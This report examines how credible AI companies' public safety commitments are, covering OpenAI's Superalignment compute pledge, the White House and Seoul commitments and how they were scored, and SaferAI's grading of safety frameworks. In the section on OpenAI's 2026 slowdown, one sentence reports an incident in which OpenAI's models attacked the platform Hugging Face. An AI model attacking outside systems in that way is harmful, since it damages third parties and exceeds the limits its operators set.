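# AI companies' claims to lead on safety, and how far their published commitments can be believed

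## What a company's safety claim says and what would make it believable

AI companies publicly describe their products as safe, predictable or accountable, and often describe themselves as more careful than their rivals. The best-known of these safety claims come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of the claims contain a safety commitment, which is a public promise to do or not do something for the sake of safety. A few commitments are now legally binding, but most are voluntary, and the company that made the promise usually also holds the evidence on whether it kept it.

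### OpenAI's computing pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a research team called Superalignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to follow human intentions, and the team was to work out how to do this for systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote that such systems could lead to human extinction and that nobody yet had a way to control them. They gave themselves four years to find one. OpenAI said it would give the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means processing power.

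Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left in the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research teams. But Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled to get compute.

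In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said the team's share of the regular quarterly budget was far smaller, and managers routinely turned down its requests for "flex" compute, the extra capacity researchers can request between budget rounds. Five of them said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. One said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but all six agreed on the main point.

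OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but it did respond to five US senators who wrote to it about the pledge in July 2024. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, asked what steps OpenAI was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was taking none, what the actual percentage was. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI continued to uphold the promise, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. He wrote that OpenAI had always meant the compute for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman restated the commitment the next day in a post on X, which NDTV carried. Neither man gave a figure for the compute actually used.

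In April 2026, Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, gave the team's share as around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's defence. Its opening lines announce a new team and 20% of compute for "this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team. Further down, OpenAI commits the 20% to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", describes the team as its "chief basic research bet" and expects many other teams to contribute. This wording lets OpenAI spend the compute outside the team, but only on superintelligence alignment. The post describes making current products like ChatGPT safer as separate, existing work, which Kwon's phrase about safety efforts across the company seems to include. There is strong evidence that the team was short of compute. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke its pledge, partly because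 the pledge's four-year period runs until July 2027.

### The documents and who stands behind them

OpenAI made this promise in a blog post. Had the same sentence appeared in a share prospectus, investors could have sued over it. Safety claims turn up in at least seven kinds of document:

| Document | Who writes it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles page or announcement | The company | Usually nobody, though advertising law reaches some factual claims |
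| Pledge to a government | The company, often to a text agreed with officials | Nobody in court; officials can complain in public |
| Safety framework: a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them | The company | Nobody, unless a law such as California's SB 53 makes it binding |
| System card: a report on a new model's tests, known risks and safeguards | The company, sometimes with outside testers' findings | Nobody, unless a law requires the contents |
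| Legal filing | The company, in the form that a law prescribes | The authority that receives it |
| Certificate | An outside body, for a fee from the company | The issuing body, which can withdraw it |
| Prospectus | The company, with its bankers and lawyers | Securities regulators and investors |

Safety frameworks depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as hacking skill, that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. The company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed one. System cards report the results and are sometimes very long. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes a 244-page card that Anthropic published in April 2026 for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

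Compliance means meeting a duty set by law, which an authority can enforce. Assurance is evidence offered to give others confidence in a claim, and its worth depends on who produced it and what they examined. An audit is a fairly demanding kind of assurance, in which an outside party examines something against stated criteria and reports an opinion. Marketing assurance is reassurance that a seller writes to win trust and that no outside party can test or enforce. A company can file every report that a statute requires and still give a hospital or a bank no good reason to rely on its model, and it can also submit to a thorough audit that no law requires. The computing pledge involved no audit and, as far as anyone has shown, no legal duty, so it was marketing assurance even if Sutskever and Leike wrote it sincerely.

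There is a respectable case for letting developers write most of these documents. Ashootosh Chand, a partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat, told Business Standard in August 2026 that developers are often best placed to understand how their own models fail, so internal testing is reasonable and expected. But he also saw an inherent tension when the same organisation builds a commercially valuable technology and certifies its safety.

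### Why companies publish

Some of the people behind these statements plainly mean them. Leike gave up a senior job and then criticised his employer in public. Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, told the news site Vox that he quit because he had lost trust in the leadership to handle the technology responsibly, and Kahn counted at least six safety researchers who had left in recent months besides the two team leaders. People rarely quit over a promise they never took seriously, but these departures are better evidence about researchers than about whoever sets the budget. Tech Brew quotes Altman telling the *New Yorker* that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety ...".

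Hiring is the motive with the most direct evidence, because the July 2023 announcement is also a job advertisement. It closes with an invitation for machine-learning researchers to apply, including those who have never worked on alignment, and describes the problem as one of the most important unsolved ones of our time. A fifth of the company's compute is attractive to researchers, who need chips to run experiments. Companies also compete for established safety staff. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro away from Anthropic in February 2026 to run its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks.

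Business customers have their own reasons to want safety documents. Sachin Panicker, chief AI officer of the software firm Fulcrum Digital, told Business Standard that his company builds on models it does not control, and that a customer's governance of AI is only as strong as the model provider's transparency. A buyer in that position will prefer the vendor that publishes more. Anthropic, which has made safety frameworks central to its identity, has told prospective investors that safety attracts customers. Neither Panicker's comments nor Anthropic's frameworks show how many sales safety brings in.

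Published commitments also help a company shape the rules it will have to follow. In May 2026 OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework, which describes how its practices line up with emerging regulation, and in June it followed with a policy agenda for legislators. These documents give legislators a model for a safety law whose terms the company already meets. Voluntary pledges might also delay legislation by giving lawmakers a reason to wait, though the evidence for this is thinner. In replying to the senators, Kwon cited the 20% pledge and a new internal safety committee to reassure them, but this doesn't show that OpenAI made those commitments for that purpose.

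A company that believes in the danger and fears losing the race has another reason to speak, which is to persuade its rivals to slow down too. Daily Sabah reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had proposed a global system to pause frontier development temporarily, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary. These are offers to act if others do, and they require little of the companies until then. Observers widely regard Anthropic's condition as nearly impossible to meet soon. Meanwhile, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI was still reporting strong progress towards building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

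Safety claims can also be aimed at investors. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public. A commentary from Fudan University reads a text by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as partly addressed to investors. Amodei lists the state transparency laws that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois, and the commentary interprets the list as a way of presenting policy engagement and early compliance as advantages. Investors can also push a company to do less on safety. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and spread the work across other teams, in what the company called streamlining ahead of its share sale. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team, and said that its head of safety, Saachi Jain, oversees the work.

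David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering," or exaggerating the danger so that governments will pass rules that sideline its competitors. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has made a similar argument. The charge has some merit, because a large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small one. A company that warns its product may be dangerously powerful is also claiming that the product is powerful.

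The campaign group Stop AI calls the commitments empty words. The academic Gary Marcus told reporters that the two companies' talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing", meant to soften a public backlash. Daily Sabah reported that both companies were then releasing new models every four to six weeks, which fits his view.

A company could overstate the danger and also do little about it. It could also be sincere and still profit from what it says. Establishing a company's motive therefore settles less than one might hope. Sacks and Marcus agree, in effect, that the companies would publish these statements whether or not they believed them. There is a theory that addresses this problem.

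### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. In the standard model, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, one party knows something and sends a message about it to a second party, who then decides what to do. The more their interests overlap, the more information the message can carry. If their interests diverge enough, the second party does best to ignore the message. For example, a developer has little reason to lie when it warns customers about a bug that would hurt both it and them, but its interest in selling a product gives it more reason to say the product is safe even if it isn't.

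*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political-science paper on credibility, starts from the same problem, that people cannot credibly share what only they know when others can see they have a motive to misstate it.

A company can make its safety claim more believable with a costly signal, an act that is easier for a company that means what it says than for one that does not. Michael Spence worked out the idea in 1973 for job applicants. Employers cannot see ability directly, but if able students find a degree easier to earn, employers can use it to identify them, even if the course taught them nothing useful. Expense alone is not enough, because a lavish advertising campaign costs an honest company as much as a dishonest one.

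CSET's *Decoding Intentions* applied this thinking to AI in 2023. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. The report is mostly about governments, with one case study on companies that release language models. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down. CSET distinguishes four kinds of cost:

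- *Tying hands* means committing oneself in front of an audience that will punish a retreat, for instance by promising publicly to test models.
- *Sunk costs* are part of the price from the start, as with licensing requirements or large investments in testing facilities.
- *Instalment costs* fall due later and keep falling due. CSET's examples are sustained verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of chips in data centres.
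- *Reducible costs* come up front, but the sender can earn them back, as a company might after investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

Under CSET's definition, a public pledge can be a costly signal, but it is only cheap talk unless customers, staff or governments reliably punish companies that break it. With that punishment, a company loses a good deal by breaking the pledge but nothing extra by keeping it, which is the difference Spence's argument requires.

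Suppose a company gains 10 when buyers believe it is careful. Publishing a safety statement costs any company 1. Passing an outside audit costs a careful company 2, because it already runs the tests and keeps the records. It would cost a careless company 15, because that company would have to set up the tests and records from nothing and delay its product while it did so.

| If buyers believe the company | Careful company | Careless company |
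|---|---|---|
| Statement alone | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Outside audit | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 15 = −5 |

Both companies publish the statement, so buyers learn nothing from it and neither company gains the 10 it hoped for. They may keep publishing it anyway, because silence would look suspicious. Only the careful company accepts the audit, so buyers can trust the company that has passed one and infer that the company that refuses is careless. Other numbers would give the same result, as long as the audit costs the careful company less than 10 and the careless company more than 10.

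That condition fails easily. If the auditor depends on the company for its fees or sees only the documents that the company selects, the careless company's cost might drop from 15 to 6. It then gains 4 by accepting the audit, both companies pass, and buyers learn no more from the certificate than they did from the statement. Delay can also make a careful company refuse. If the audit lasts four months and a rival releases its model in two, the careful company's true cost could be 12, and buyers who take its refusal as a sign of carelessness are wrong. If being believed is worth 30 just before a share sale, even the careless company will spend 15 to pass. This is a good outcome if the 15 goes to real safeguards and a bad one if it goes to concealment.

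Real costs are also much harder to see than those in the example. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities too dangerous for a broad release and gave access only to selected partners, so that defenders could prepare. It presumably gave up revenue, which a company indifferent to the risk would have been less willing to do. But the decision also publicized that Anthropic had built something extraordinary, and an outsider cannot easily subtract the value of that publicity from the lost revenue.

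OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 raises a similar difficulty. The company paused some of its frontier training and added monitoring that increases the compute needed for the work it covers by about a fifth, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). The resemblance to the 2023 pledge, which allotted compute to research, is a coincidence. Overhead on that scale is a real instalment cost in CSET's sense. Yet OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites, as one reason for the slowdown, an incident in which the company's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After that, even a fairly careless company might have decided that pausing would harm it less than carrying on.

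### From adjectives to claims that someone can check

Auditors can't test whether a company is "predictable", "accountable" or "safe" until someone defines those words. Each can be restated as a claim that could turn out to be false.

A developer that calls its model "predictable" could state, before release, how often the model will exceed the permissions a user has given it on a fixed set of tasks, and promise notice of any update that changes the rate. Outsiders could then run the tasks and compare their results with the stated rate. In Business Standard, Panicker worries about this kind of unpredictability, in which an update changes the behaviour of a customer's automated agent and nobody notices until the agent has acted many times.

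A company that claims to be accountable needs to say who decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, who can overrule that person, and how soon the company must publish an incident. The dispute over the Preparedness team was partly about this. The Next Web objected that one named team had owned the decision under the old arrangement, and that outsiders could not tell who owned it under the new one. OpenAI's answer met some of the objection by naming Jain, which was more informative about accountability than a page of principles would have been.

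"Safe" is the hardest of the three because it has no definite meaning until someone specifies a harm, a user and a comparison. A company could replace "our model is safe" with the claim that, in a test of a stated length, novices who used the model got no further towards making a dangerous pathogen than novices with a search engine. That claim is narrow, and a model that satisfied it could still be dangerous in other ways, but someone could show the claim to be wrong.

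### Five questions for a commitment

Promises about conduct need a slightly different test from claims about a product. Five questions do most of the work:

1. Is it precise?
2. Can outsiders observe whether the company keeps it?
3. Who checks?
4. What does breaking it cost?
5. Who can change it?

The computing pledge gave a percentage, a starting date and a period, but it was still ambiguous in practice. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The pledge also covered only a share of the compute secured by July 2023. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, so that the pledge covered 20. If the company later grew to 1,000 units, those 20 would be 2% of the total, and OpenAI could keep its word while nearly everyone believed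 that it was spending a fifth. The senators seem to have believed something like this, since they asked about 20% of the company's computing resources without mentioning a date, and Kwon's reply did little to correct them.

Outsiders could observe almost nothing. What the public knows about the team's allotment comes from anonymous staff, at a time when OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. (Altman said that he had not known of the clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it.)

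OpenAI appointed nobody to check whether it kept the pledge. Reporters and senators tried to, but they had no power to see the accounts. On 16 November 2026 the company announced a pilot with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside a company, not only to a finished model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the four participating organisations will evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. This description does not mention research budgets, so the pilot probably would not cover the pledge.

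After breaking the pledge, OpenAI suffered bad press, a letter from five senators and the loss of researchers it had worked hard to recruit. The damage was real, and perhaps considerable for a company that depends on a few hundred specialists, but it is hard to attribute to the broken pledge alone because Sutskever had also fallen out with Altman over the failed dismissal. Customers do not seem to have minded, since OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026. The pledge was therefore a fairly weak form of what CSET calls tying hands.

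OpenAI could change the pledge without anyone else's agreement and without announcing it. It could dissolve the team, describe the purpose more broadly and still say that the commitment stood. Its mission statement carries more weight than the pledge but has been no more stable. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company eventually removed the word "safely" from the statement, around the time it restructured as a for-profit business.

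Given these answers, the pledge was good evidence in July 2023 of what Sutskever and Leike wanted, but weak evidence of what the company would spend.

### Safety-washing

The usual accusation in a case like this is safety-washing. *Beware safety-washing*, an essay written for the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a big priority for a company. The term is modelled on greenwashing, and the essay gives the example of a hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake and keeps the money it saves on laundry.

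Its list of likely forms includes choosing whichever theory of safety is most convenient, using the word "safety" for milder goals such as polite output, and setting up a safety team that features in publicity but has little power. The last resembles Superalignment as Kahn's sources remember it, although the essay describes a general pattern and doesn't mention the team. The author sees several harms: talented people take jobs they would otherwise refuse, the public relaxes too early, and a company that gets credit for safety without spending on it has less reason to start. The author also concedes that some of these half-measures may be better than nothing.

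The charge is hard to prove because it requires showing what real safety work would have looked like, and experts disagree about that. When Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company would put more weight on testing the models it was building and less on theories about controlling future ones. Leike's supporters can call that approach convenient for the company, but many serious researchers would defend it on the ground that they learn more from systems that exist. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, thinks that the real dangers are present ones, such as surveillance and lost jobs, and that even a fully funded Superalignment team would have left them untouched. One defence of breaking up a central safety team, set out in The Next Web, is that analysts who sit beside the engineers may catch more problems than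 a separate department whose warnings nobody acts on.

None of these disagreements affects whether a company did what it said it would do. A precise commitment is useful because the company has set the standard itself, so a critic can show a failure with facts about its conduct, without an agreed theory of safety. Checking the computing pledge requires two missing facts: how much compute OpenAI had secured on 5 July 2023, and how much of that it has since devoted to superintelligence alignment. OpenAI could publish both figures when the four years end.

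## Pledges to governments in 2023 and 2024, and how they were scored

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight safety commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023, sixteen days after OpenAI announced its computing pledge. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force.

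The text ran to three pages. In the July round it covered only models more powerful than any then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. For the September round, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, presumably because few of the new signatories were likely to build a rival to GPT-4.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House created no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their word. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. For a first-anniversary article in *MIT Technology Review*, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and her colleagues, who worked at Brown, Harvard and Stanford,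 then attempted a more systematic assessment.

### Eight commitments and thirty indicators

They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the text that they could turn into a yes-or-no question. With 16 companies, that made 480 judgements. The table gives the average score for each commitment.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming: attacking one's own models to find their flaws, with internal staff and outside experts | 3 | 35% |
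| Sharing information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 3 | 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them | 4 | 92% |
| Publishing models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks, including bias, privacy and harm to children | 4 | 55% |
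| Applying AI to society's greatest challenges and educating the public | 3 | 35% |

Two of the researchers independently scored every pair, each giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs (about 76%), and the whole group settled the rest by discussion. The researchers accepted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, which ruled out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They did this partly for fairness, since every company could raise its score by publishing more.

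OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points, or 13%. The mean was 53%, although Wang and colleagues give 52% in the abstract on the conference's website. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps to advertise the models. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology's nature, limitations and impact.

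### How one commitment became a score

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so governments have put a lot of emphasis on this commitment. It has three parts, each scored as one indicator. A company should keep weights in "an appropriately secure environment", run a programme to detect insider threats such as a disloyal employee, and limit access to people "whose job function requires it".

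Anthropic scored two out of three. It got the first point for saying it was introducing two-party controls, under which no one can access the weights alone, and other security practices. It got the second because its safety framework mentioned an insider risk programme. The researchers withheld the third because the framework described tools for managing access but did not say specifically that these tools restricted access to weights.

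Google scored one out of three. It had stated that only staff with a business need had access, but had published nothing about securing the weights of its Gemini models and nothing clear about insider threats. Meta scored zero. It had said it intended to detect insider threats, but the researchers found no evidence that it had done so.

The average for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The figures differ because the researchers decided that Palantir did not develop frontier models and gave it all three points by default. Without those points, the companies earned 8 of a possible 48 (17%), and eleven scored zero. With them, the total is 11 of 48 (23%), and ten scored zero. Leaving Palantir out seems fairer than either, and gives 8 of 45 (18%). The finding holds under all three calculations, but the default points matter when comparing companies.

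Points for questions that did not apply to a company matter more for the commitment on marking AI-made content. Eight of the sixteen companies had no flagship model that produced audio or images, and each received all four points for questions about such models. If those questions are dropped for these eight companies, Anthropic's score falls from 80% to 77%, level with Google's, and Inflection's falls from 37% to 27%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many companies met this commitment only because it did not apply to them. They recommend that future commitments fit each company's role, so that companies do not promise to protect model weights they do not have.

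### What a zero and a one mean

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. Google presumably does something to secure the weights of Gemini, and a company might reasonably keep the details from thieves. Wang and colleagues concede this, but they note that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure must be possible. OpenAI scored zero on empowering its trust and safety team because its documents described a Safety and Security Committee and did not mention a team of that name. That score may reflect OpenAI's structure more than its conduct.

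A score of one is weaker evidence than it looks, because it usually relies on the company's own account. Nobody inspected Anthropic's insider risk programme or tested the access service that OpenAI says it built. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company was doing something contrary elsewhere, so the scores don't reflect backward steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research because of its Preparedness Framework, although it dissolved its Superalignment team during the same period.

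Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, also scored far higher in the study than other companies, with a mean of 74% against 41%. A small part of that gap comes from the scoring method, because the researchers counted membership as evidence of sharing information, worth up to two of the 30 points. The first seven signatories also scored higher than the September group (69% against 45%). The researchers suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments more closely. There are no scores from before July 2023, so nobody can tell how much signing the commitments changed what companies did.

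The study measures disclosure well. Disclosure was one of the White House's stated aims, since it said it wanted to build public trust, and a company that keeps its promise without telling anyone does little to build that trust.

### Sending the companies a test report

In a less formal exercise in February 2024, a researcher acting in a private capacity looked at how signatories of the American commitments, and of similar pledges to the British government, received reports of flaws in their models and security. The researcher reviewed the published procedures, submitted test reports to see whether the procedures worked, and scored each company out of 20.

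Google and Nvidia got full marks, Microsoft got 18, Anthropic 13, OpenAI 12, Amazon 6 and Stability AI 1. A company could have earned 17 points by listing an email address and replying to messages sent there. Most did not do this, although every company had a press contact that could be found in minutes.

These results disagree sharply with the scores that Wang and colleagues gave on the related commitment, which concerned rewards for reporting flaws.

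| Company | Published evidence of rewards (Wang and colleagues) | Response to test reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 of 2 | 13 of 20 |
| OpenAI | 2 of 2 | 12 of 20 |
| Google | 1 of 2 | 20 of 20 |
| Nvidia | 0 of 2 | 20 of 20 |

The scores disagree partly because the two exercises took place ten months apart, and because offering money for bug reports is different from answering them promptly. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have improved in the meantime. Still, a person who had found a dangerous flaw in early 2024 would have learned more from the second column of scores than from the first. The test was also easy to run, since it required only someone willing to write to the companies as a member of the public would, without confidential information or the companies' cooperation.

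### Companies' own accounts

Several signatories published their own accounts of how they had kept their commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues gave that point only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme for security flaws without saying that the programme covered its AI systems.

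The researchers singled out Anthropic's page as a good example because it matched each commitment with the company's actions. Anthropic still maintains the page as part of its "Transparency Hub", last updated on 23 July 2026. The current version is organized by practice, such as risk assessment or cybersecurity, and lists the related pledges under each heading. A reader can quickly learn that Anthropic has given models to the British and American government testing institutes, or that it protects models with two-party controls and checks on each user's access.

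Some entries are precise enough to check. Anthropic says that it publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and that outside parties may review it. Other entries are looser. Anthropic lists methods for assessing risk that it "may employ", which would remain true if it used none. The page describes how Anthropic is "meeting and working towards" its commitments, so a reader has to work out entry by entry which ones it has already met. The page is fairly high-grade marketing assurance. It is useful to an outsider who wants to start checking, but the company under examination wrote and edited it.

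### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, as well as firms from France, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later.

These commitments were more demanding than the White House's. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework that set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. It promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. It also agreed to assign responsibility for safety internally and to be open about how it was carrying out the commitments, although it could withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive information.

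The companies were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), only four companies had published one by September 2024. By November 2025 at least 12 had published or announced one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that over half of these announcements came in 2025. The public deadline probably had some effect.

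*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had still not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung, which also signed, are neither on that list nor among the 12 companies whose frameworks the study assessed. No government penalised the latecomers, and the commitments didn't provide for penalties. The arrangement embarrassed only the companies that had agreed to it, since Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, broke no promise by having no framework.

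### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Two cases in 2025 tested whether companies that had published a framework followed it when they had a product to release.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card (also called a system card). Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. In mid-April, Google published a six-page card, which critics found thin and which did not mention Google's own safety framework. It published a longer version at the end of the month.

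In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Google DeepMind told *Time* that it was fulfilling the commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the British government's AI Security Institute.

Google can reasonably argue that it didn't breach the Seoul text, which asks for transparency but doesn't say that a report must appear on the day of release. Stelling and colleagues observe that Google's own framework doesn't commit it to publishing system cards either. The White House pledge is harder for Google to answer, since the signatories promised to publish reports on significant new public releases. Calling a release experimental is a weak defense when anyone can use the model. A model card is meant to tell people about risks while they are deciding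 whether to use a model, and by mid-April many had been using this one for three weeks.

xAI's case is harder to defend. It published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, with specific capability thresholds and a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards. The draft promised a revised version within three months, and the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. In July xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. Researchers at rival companies criticised the release. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI on safety, answered on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results. A model card appeared in August, about six weeks after the model.

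The final framework came out in the same month. Stelling and colleagues compared it with the draft and found that xAI had removed the specific capability thresholds. It did so after releasing Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds. xAI also replaced a firm commitment to outside testing of safeguards with a statement that it "may" give vetted outsiders fuller versions of its publications.

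There could be a good reason for this. The thresholds might have been badly chosen, since a score on a standard test is only a rough guide to real danger, and xAI had labelled the document a draft. But without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether xAI was correcting a mistake or weakening its commitments, though the timing makes the second seem more likely.

### SaferAI's scoring of the frameworks

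Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing the risks of AI, examined what the 12 frameworks commit companies to do. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped them into four areas of equal weight, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A framework received 0% for not mentioning a practice, 25% for addressing it partly, and 100% for leaving almost no room for improvement. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth, then two others reviewed all the scores.

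Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, according to the study.

| Area | Median | Best company | Copying the best provisions |
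|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating them with safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The last column is the most useful part of the study because it separates two kinds of failure. A low figure for analysis may mean that nobody yet knows how to do it well. The figure for governance is high because companies have between them already promised most of what the criteria describe, often by borrowing from banking or nuclear power, so a company with weak governance can't claim that the methods don't exist yet.

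No company scored above 25% on defining its risk tolerance. One criterion is a plain statement of the most risk a company will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths from biological weapons or an amount of economic damage from hacking. Several companies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, which leaves them free to decide later what those words mean.

All 12 scored close to zero on looking for kinds of danger nobody has thought of yet. Safeguards against losing control of a model were also weak, and the frameworks mostly described research the company hoped to do. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Seven of the 12 did not mention internal audit.

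The promises to stop were weak as well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50%, for saying what they would do if safeguards proved inadequate. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Meta's promise to stop applies if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply where a competitor's model already could. OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to consider what rivals were doing, and Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released similar capabilities without such safeguards. If every company adopted the same clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them, although one company's restraint does achieve less when the same danger already exists elsewhere.

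It would be partly unfair to treat a score of 34% as a failing grade. The criteria describe an ideal that Stelling and colleagues themselves call aspirational, and nuclear power had decades and several accidents in which to develop its methods. They also scored only the text of the frameworks. xAI earned 75% on the criterion for public disclosure of risks, the joint highest score, despite having released Grok 4 without a model card. Google, by contrast, scored 20% overall here, where cautious phrasing loses points, but 77% when Wang and colleagues assessed what it had published about its conduct. Other assessments that cover more than frameworks, including the Future of Life Institute's grades, put Google DeepMind clearly above Meta.

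Scoring companies on their promises also favours those that can make them easily. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five leading developers. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance, which is more than any of the five promised. The larger companies may need to copy this, but a company without a dangerous model gives up little by promising to handle one carefully, a possibility that Stelling and colleagues mention. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

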